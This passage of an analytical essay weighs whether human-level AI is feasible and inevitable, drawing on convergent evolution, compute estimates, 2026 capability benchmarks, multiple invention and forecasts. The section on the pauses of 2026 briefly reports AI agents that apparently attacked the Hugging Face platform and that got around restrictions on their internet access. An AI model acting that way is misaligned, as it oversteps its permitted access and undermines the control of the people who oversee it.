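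| Self-replication | Achieved in software, but not by a machine working from raw materials | Programs that copy their own code | Unfinished after more than 70 years |

Engineers developed sonar quickly because the principle is simple. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from something 1,500 metres away. Engineers did not learn this from bats, since the zoologist Donald Griffin did not show that bats navigate by echo until around 1940, two decades after navies had begun to use sonar. But animals get more than distance from an echo. For decades, the US Navy has trained dolphins to find mines because they do well in shallow, cluttered water where machines struggle.

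Machine vision took much longer than researchers expected. In 1966, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Neural networks reached roughly human accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs only around 2015. Their design borrowed loosely from the visual cortex, so biology helped more here than it did with sonar. Cameras could form images as well as the eye more than a century earlier, but this did little to help machines recognise what the images showed.

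Commercial solar panels turn more than 20 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while crops typically store about 1 per cent through photosynthesis. But plants store that energy as sugar, and they build their own leaves. The chemist Giacomo Ciamician proposed making fuel from sunlight in 1912. Researchers can now do it in small laboratory devices, though not cheaply enough to compete with other fuels.

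Self-replication is the clearest case where engineers have failed to match evolution. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself, and programs that do so are now common, but physical machines are far behind. RepRap, a 3D printer that its designers hoped would reproduce, can print many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. In 2010, Craig Venter's team made a bacterial genome from chemicals and used it to take over a living cell, but the cell itself was a product of evolution.

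Engineers may also match a biological function without matching its efficiency. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on AI forecasting, notes that one could expect human designs to be better than evolved ones because designers don't rely on blind chance, or worse because much of biology is beyond present technology. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, describes a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that favours the second view. In it, human products typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run.

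These cases are too few and too hand-picked to give a success rate, as the calculations with Laplace's rule showed. But they suggest that engineers do well when they can separate a function from the organism and achieve it with large, simple parts, and badly when the function depends on molecular machinery that builds and repairs itself. Intelligence seems closer to the first kind of function, because a computer can process information without growing or healing. Someone who thinks minds require living cells would put it in the second.

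### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires computers fast enough to repeat evolution's search. To test it, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many computer operations the search would take. They assumed that 10<sup>19</sup> insects each have 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Simulating a neuron takes between about 1 and 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time.

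They concluded that this would require 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>51</sup> operations over a year (about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds). The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their stated inputs give at least 10<sup>34</sup> operations per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> in total. Even the lower published rate was far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and they expected a century of steady hardware improvement would not close the gap.

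Cotra, working for Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as one of several "anchors" for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She reasoned that the typical animal in our ancestry was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at a time, each performing 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is

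10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup>.

She gave this anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

One objection is that simulating evolution requires simulating an environment as well as brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares evolution with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. Training it meant simulating both the board and the player. A world like the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total computation, since the game needs only about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. A planet with a realistic atmosphere could add far more than the brains themselves. Shulman and Bostrom had already replied to this kind of worry that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a copy of nature, but nobody knows how simple it could be.

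*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* counts atoms instead of neurons, because selection acts on whole organisms and a heart matters to survival as much as a brain does. Its total of 10<sup>70</sup> operations is another error, because its inputs multiply to 10<sup>60</sup>: 10<sup>28</sup> atoms per person, 10<sup>10</sup> people, a factor of a million for everything else, one operation per atom per second and 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Either figure is an upper bound on the operations needed to repeat evolution, not an estimate of what building intelligence requires.

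In a rough draft titled *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. They meant their estimates as upper bounds, but the estimates were still slightly below Cotra's.

For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This was the largest training run Epoch AI had identified by September 2025. Developers often keep such figures private, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes, so there may since have been larger runs with no published estimate.

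| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training GPT-4, released in 2023 (Epoch AI) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Evolution, from energy (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Evolution, from nematodes (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Evolution, from insect neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>51</sup> |

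Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation, 10<sup>41</sup> operations, is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate closing the gap would take another 20 years. The energy supply would probably run out before then. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the same efficiency, 10<sup>41</sup> operations would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 40,000 years.

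Engineers therefore built present AI systems without the vast search that the argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on. Evolution used far more computation, but that gap does not measure how far AI still has to go, because nobody has shown that human-level AI needs as much computation as evolution used.

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as a human brain performs in its first 32 years. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network usually starts with random parameters. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so any inherited instructions for building a brain must fit within that. Cotra considered whether researchers could search among similarly compact descriptions, which would reduce her estimate to about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations. She was sceptical because they would have to either work out how genes specify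 a brain or invent something equally good. Developers of language models found another source of ready-made knowledge in human writing.

### Learning from human text

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Predicting well requires more than grammar, since it helps to have learned how a proof, a recipe or a legal argument works in order to continue one. The text contains the results of thousands of years of human thought, and nobody has to label it, because the next word is the correct answer. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, stresses how unusual this resource is. People accumulated it over decades for their own purposes, and no comparable record exists of people acting in the physical world.

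Language and open-ended cumulative culture are the two abilities that only humans are known to have evolved. A language model doesn't have to evolve either of them. It doesn't need a long childhood, a social group or hands, because those traits had to come together only once, in our ancestors, and engineers can now train it on the writing and mathematics that followed. So even if the constellation objection is right about evolution, it doesn't carry over to AI.

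The success of language models is weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life or on almost none. Either way, any engineers who exist have their own species' writing to train models on, and the training may work about equally well.

Their success is some evidence against Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, though, because fairly simple networks have learned a wide range of abilities through small adjustments. It doesn't show whether a similarly gradual path existed for animals, which had no text to learn from.

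Models also learn from text much less efficiently than people do. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Demski replies in the dialogue with Benson-Tilsen that models may not inherently need so much. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, researchers matched the 2019 model GPT-2 by adjusting the design and training on the same data more times. GPT-2 was far below human level, but the result shows that a network can learn a good deal of language without brain structures that evolved for it.

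Learning from human text could also limit how far language models progress. Demski first argued that the models had gone from writing like a schoolchild to writing like a graduate student in six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, since the models learn from what humans write. Demski accepted that this defeats the argument as he had stated it.

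He then pointed out that developers had already changed the method twice. From 2022, they also trained models on people's judgments of which answers were better. People can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. From 2024, developers had models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct ones. This creates new training data instead of using up old text, and it works best where checking is easy, as in mathematics and programming.

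### What AI systems could do by autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI systems had advanced well beyond those that Demski and Benson-Tilsen discussed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. OpenAI's flagship model scored 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), up from 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier and 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The index is useful for comparing models, but no point on it marks human level.

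ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of learning something new. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

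The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although METR later corrected the values for recent models, cutting them by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do every office task that takes a person two days.

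Open-ended research lacks such clear criteria. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with a GPT-5.6 model on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the study tests something close to what human-level AI would have to do, and its judges had researched the same questions themselves.

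### Is novelty the missing ability?

Benson-Tilsen had predicted this kind of failure. He gave three reasons to doubt that systems like those of 2025 were close to human-level AI: they did badly on truly novel tasks, they needed far more data than people, and they couldn't do many things that a person with the same knowledge could. He also asked why anyone should expect success on one set of tasks to carry over to tasks that require real originality.

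Demski shared some of these doubts, based on his own experience. He found language models excellent at explaining category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he moved away from textbook examples. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the models tended to produce a plausible argument with a hidden logical error, often assuming what they had to prove.

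This last example quickly became outdated. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how important the results are. But the general claim that language models cannot prove anything new is no longer tenable. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken the claim that they cannot handle unfamiliar problems.

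A narrower version of Benson-Tilsen's doubt fits the evidence better. Systems have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can grade the answer and developers can therefore give them unlimited practice. They have done worse on tasks that require judging which question matters and whether a result is interesting. This might be a lasting limit, or developers might learn to train that judgment next.

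Demski expects developers to keep finding ways around such limits because they can try again after each failure, which he compares to playing whack-a-mole with unlimited attempts. That is an advantage over the single attempt we have observed on Earth. But more attempts help only if researchers learn something from each one about what to try next, and Benson-Tilsen worries that patching one weakness at a time may not produce the missing ideas.

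### What the biological analogy still adds

When Moravec wrote in 1976, animals were almost the only evidence that general intelligence could be built, because no machine had anything like it. Even in 2012, Shulman and Bostrom had little other evidence. People can now test machines directly on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Once machines have an ability, such as conversation or object recognition, evidence from octopuses and crows adds nothing to the case that engineers can build it.

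Cotra's forecast illustrates how much measurements can matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was roughly right about the growth in computing but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She had expected training to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but researchers were making it about three times as efficient. Dropping every anchor, including the evolution anchor, except a middling one based on the human brain would barely change her forecast. The evolution anchor, her most elaborate biological comparison, mattered much less than the rate of algorithmic progress, which she said she had researched very little.

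Direct evidence is less decisive about abilities that machines still lack. Erden argues that neural networks cannot keep learning as animals do, because training on a new task overwrites what they learned before. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with new ones, which becomes harder as the amount to remember grows. He overstates the problem when he calls present methods completely incapable of continual learning, since developers regularly add abilities to existing models without destroying most of the old ones. But a model in everyday use generally does not update its parameters from each experience, whereas a crow's brain changes throughout its life.

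Crows, octopuses and mammals all learn continuously, from few examples and in a changing physical world. Much of the brain organisation that supports this evolved separately in each group, so such learning was probably not a fluke once animals had neurons. If engineers fail to reproduce it for another decade, that will be a reason to doubt their methods before concluding that the ability is extraordinarily rare. But its repeated evolution doesn't show which method to try, just as the sixty origins of C4 photosynthesis haven't shown plant scientists how to build it into rice.

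## From feasible to inevitable

Human-level AI could be feasible and still never be built. People have to keep working on it, with enough time, money and computing power, without a lasting decision or catastrophe stopping them before they succeed. The chance of success also must not dwindle over the years, as it would if researchers ran out of promising ideas. Calling human-level AI inevitable means claiming that all these conditions hold in every realistic future, and repeated evolution is not evidence for any of them.

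### Why "eventually" needs its own argument

Many people think that anything feasible must happen sooner or later, because even a small yearly chance adds up. If the chance of success is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one success in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At 1 per cent a year, that comes to 63 per cent after 100 years and 95 per cent after 300.

If the chance instead starts at 1 per cent a year and halves after each decade, the yearly chances add up to only 20 percentage points over all future time (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), and the chance that success ever comes is about 18 per cent. In general, success is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

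The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI could plausibly fall over time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites economists' estimates that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and fell at that rate, the chance of ever reaching human-level AI would be about 23 per cent. Spending on AI has so far grown fast enough to outweigh any such decline, but it cannot outgrow the world economy indefinitely. AI systems that did research themselves might raise the yearly chance instead.

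The possibility of a permanent stop also limits the total chance of success. If in each year there is a chance *p* of success and a chance *q* of a catastrophe or permanent ban, the chance that success comes first is *p*/(*p* + *q*). With *p* at 1 per cent and *q* at 0.5 per cent, that chance is two thirds, even with unlimited time.

Under Davidson's rule, the yearly chance of success starts at 1/300 and falls as failures accumulate. The cumulative probability still approaches 100 per cent, but slowly, reaching 50 per cent after about 300 years and 95 per cent after about 5,700. Davidson separately allows a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, which would cap the total at 90 per cent.

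| Yearly chance of success | Within 100 years | Within 300 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 1% | 63% | 95% | Certain |
| Steady 1%, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a lasting stop | 52% | 66% | 67% |
| Davidson's rule, starting at 1/300, if AGI is possible | 25% | 50% | Certain |
| 1%, halving every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |

### Inventions that several people made independently

Convergent evolution has a parallel in technology, where separate inventors sometimes arrive at the same invention. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their view that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

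In *Convergence*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2010) explicitly compares invention with biology and argues that if we replayed history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. His best example is a formula that engineers need to calculate how much material will sustain a nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each found it in secrecy. But their versions differed, and only two teams used the formula in their experiments. Kelly concludes that a general type of invention, such as the electric light bulb, is inevitable, but its particular form, such as a tungsten coil in an oval bulb, is not.

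Independent invention is common among famous technologies. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter reviewed about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person or team had described a workable idea or seriously tried to build it. In 72 cases, more than one had succeeded or come close. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley reports that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident.

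Like a list of evolved capabilities, these samples are flawed because they contain only successes. Alchemists in several civilisations independently tried to make gold, and inventors in many countries have designed perpetual motion machines, but lists of multiple inventions leave these efforts out. The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected more than 260 cases himself, pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that inevitability holds "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions".

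Merton also held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that some appear single only because news of the first makes other researchers drop the problem. He had good evidence that researchers do this, and the first phototrophs may have kept others from evolving in a similar way. But his view is hard to test, because if every discovery made only once counts as a multiple that publication cut short, no record of discoveries could count against inevitability.

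In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy avoids part of the difficulty by looking at ordinary research as well as famous breakthroughs. He finds that in several fields a project has about a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being beaten to its result by someone else. If that is the yearly chance, and it stays constant, the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. For an important idea that attracts many researchers, he suggests the yearly chance might be 10 per cent, which would lower the 20-year figure to 12 per cent.

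Human-level AI belongs with the important ideas, because everyone can see its value in advance and many laboratories are pursuing it. At most, independent invention supports the conclusion that if one laboratory gave up, another would probably continue. It does not show that the work would continue if all of them gave up, or if a government stopped them all at once. Merton warned that cutting the number of researchers on a problem could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

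#### Shared causes

Inventions by people who have never met can still share causes. Potter notes that once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it for signals, motion and light. They also had the same materials and the same problems to solve. They worked independently, but their inventions all depended on what came before, just as the camera eyes of octopuses and humans both depend on inherited opsins.

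Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion. Kelly relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that the number of discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if discoveries were chance events with similar odds. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reanalysed Simonton's data and three other collections. In all four, it found far more discoveries with many discoverers than the Poisson model predicts, and it concluded that multiple discoveries are not independent.

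Li and colleagues still describe breakthroughs as inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their new evidence for this is weak. They count papers as the same discovery if each displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. But in nearly four in ten cases, the new paper and the one it displaced were in different fields. Their data also contain no breakthroughs that everyone missed.

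Isolated groups of researchers are a better test, because they are more like separate lineages. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides could hardly read each other's journals, and Clancy cites evidence that their topics drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. When contact improved around 1990, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped Diaconis for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in the United States could solve it, but Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Important ideas may have crossed the border or arisen on both sides, but many other ideas remained on only one side.

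Kelly offers similar evidence from before modern communication, arguing in *Progression of the Inevitable* that separate continents developed technologies in much the same order. Writing fits this pattern, since people in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented it without contact. The wheel is harder to fit, because Mesoamerican craftsmen made small wheeled figures, but nobody in the Americas is known to have used wheeled vehicles before Europeans arrived. This was probably in part because there were no suitable animals to pull them. Wheeled vehicles were feasible, but for many centuries nobody had enough reason to develop them.

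Today's AI laboratories are much less isolated from each other than Soviet and American mathematicians were. Nearly all of their leading language models are based on the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and the laboratories train them on much the same text with similar chips. When several laboratories reach the same capability within months of each other, it is therefore closer to a single origin than to several independent ones. If this approach has a limit, all of them will probably reach it.

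### Feasible technologies that people held back

People have sometimes chosen not to develop technologies they could have developed. After Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and no one has credibly shown that they cloned one. In the 1960s and 1970s, American engineers tested nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release natural gas. The explosions moved earth and released gas, but fallout, cost and public opposition ended the programme.

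Other attempts at restraint did not stop everyone. Most scientists opposed starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

These precedents show that feasible technologies are not always used, but restraint was easier in most of these cases than it would be with AI. Few people wanted cloned babies or nuclear-dug canals, whereas human-level AI could bring enormous profits and military advantages. Developers can also earn money from less capable systems along the way. However, training the largest models requires conspicuous data centres and specialised chips from very few manufacturers. A government could find these more easily than a secret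 laboratory growing bacteria.

Restraint would also have to last. A 50-year ban would refute a forecast for 2050, but not the claim that human-level AI will exist eventually. Because that claim has no date, it is harder to refute but less useful for planning.

### Who calls it inevitable

Fisher and Severini trace the claim about AI to the singularity, a supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In 1983, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that the singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict how it would happen, and that this didn't matter. Ten years later he added that it was inevitable because so much would be at stake that people would do whatever it took to be the first to build superintelligent machines.

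The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further by including evolution. He plots the origin of life, the emergence of brains capable of abstract thought and the development of technology on one accelerating curve, and he calls the singularity our "destiny". Unlike the argument from repeated origins, his relies on the pace of a single history, so observation selection is a serious problem for it. Kurzweil also chose the milestones knowing the outcome.

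More recent advocates rely on technology and competition. In 2021, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the future that technological progress would bring "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also treats exponential progress as certain, citing demand, falling costs and the incentives of companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious, and considers superintelligence likely only if it turns out to be feasible and technological trends continue.

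People reject inevitability for different reasons. The philosopher John Searle doubted that anything non-biological could be genuinely intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith call human-level AI impossible, while van Rooij and colleagues call it intractable. The forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that technologies can grow exponentially for a while but expects growth to level off in an S-shaped curve. He used this method in 2005 to predict that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini report that it is now around 92 per cent in the United States. The economist Daron Acemoglu declines to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

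Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who thinks AGI is coming soon must accept three things: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable must be certain of all three. This seems right for claims about the near future but too demanding for the claim that AGI will arrive eventually. A constant 1 per cent chance each year requires no exponential growth, yet it gives a 95 per cent chance over three centuries.

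Their other argument is more damaging. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. A company that expects its rivals to succeed has a strong reason to race them, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. The outcome would then depend on beliefs and incentives that people can change.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (April 2026), Steels says they find it inevitable that AI development will eventually use evolution. This is a much narrower claim than that human-level AI is inevitable, because it only predicts a method, and researchers already use evolutionary algorithms in a limited way. The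 researchers also warn that evolving systems could become dangerous well before AGI, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. They recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce, so they evidently think people can still choose what happens.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that AI models can already be copied, varied and selected. But it cautions that present trends are not yet evidence of a major transition, because similar changes also occur in ordinary evolution.

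### What the pauses of 2026 show

In 2026, the leading companies showed that they could pause some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

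OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

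These decisions show that companies can interrupt AI development, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone will end it. Each company acted alone, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. If the chance of developing human-level AI were a steady 1 per cent a year, a two-week pause every year would lower it to about 0.96 per cent. The chance over 100 years would fall only from 63 to 62 per cent.

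A lasting slowdown would require agreement among competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. By early October 2026, the companies had shown more willingness to pause than many people expected, but no binding agreement prevented them from resuming.

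### Current forecasts and their conditions

Forecasts of human-level AI differ partly because they describe different events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. Its demanding definition requires AI to do better than a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about a weaker and a stricter version of AGI in its July 2026 list of questions. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about both capability and employment.

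| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a limited set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus | A "general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test | 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
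| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The last two dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional. Its experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is their median date if that happens. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, although multiplying medians is only approximate. The panel evidently considers AGI likely this century but not inevitable. The experts may be too cautious, since the institute says recent test results suggest they substantially underestimate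 progress.

None of these forecasts depends on the evolutionary argument. Cotra's earlier forecast included an evolution anchor, but she gave it little weight. The evolution of brains may make some respondents more confident that AGI is possible, but they base their dates on observed progress in AI.

### Two assessors

Suppose two people combine these judgments to estimate the chance that human-level AI will exist by 2100. Each multiplies the chance that it is feasible, the chance that people keep working on it if it is, and the chance that they succeed by then if they do. The numbers are illustrative.

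| Judgment | Confident assessor | Doubtful assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is feasible | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Sustained effort succeeds in time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Effort continues | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Human-level AI by 2100 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The evidence from evolution bears on whether human-level AI is feasible. Its strength depends on how we choose a comparison class, count independent origins and correct for observation selection, and on whether we accept the objections from irreducible complexity or an unlikely combination of traits. Existing machines also provide evidence, which both assessors think makes feasibility very likely.

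The estimate of whether sustained effort would succeed depends on how far engineers can get with methods unlike evolution's. The confident assessor, like Demski, expects developers to keep finding ways around each limit. The doubtful assessor shares Benson-Tilsen's suspicion that important ideas are still missing, and thinks the yearly chance of success could fade before anyone finds them. To estimate whether effort will continue, both have to judge how likely a catastrophe or a lasting ban is, and whether the pauses of 2026 were brief interruptions or the start of something longer.

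If the doubtful assessor adopted the confident one's figure for feasibility, the result would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40. Adopting the figure for continued effort instead would raise it to 0.43, and the figure for success would raise it to 0.68. More examples of convergent evolution would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, which is mostly about engineering.

Even the confident assessor's estimate falls far short of inevitability. If "inevitable" means a chance of at least 99 per cent, and the three inputs are equal, each must be above 0.996. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that human-level AI is feasible would have to be completely certain of the other two inputs to reach that threshold.
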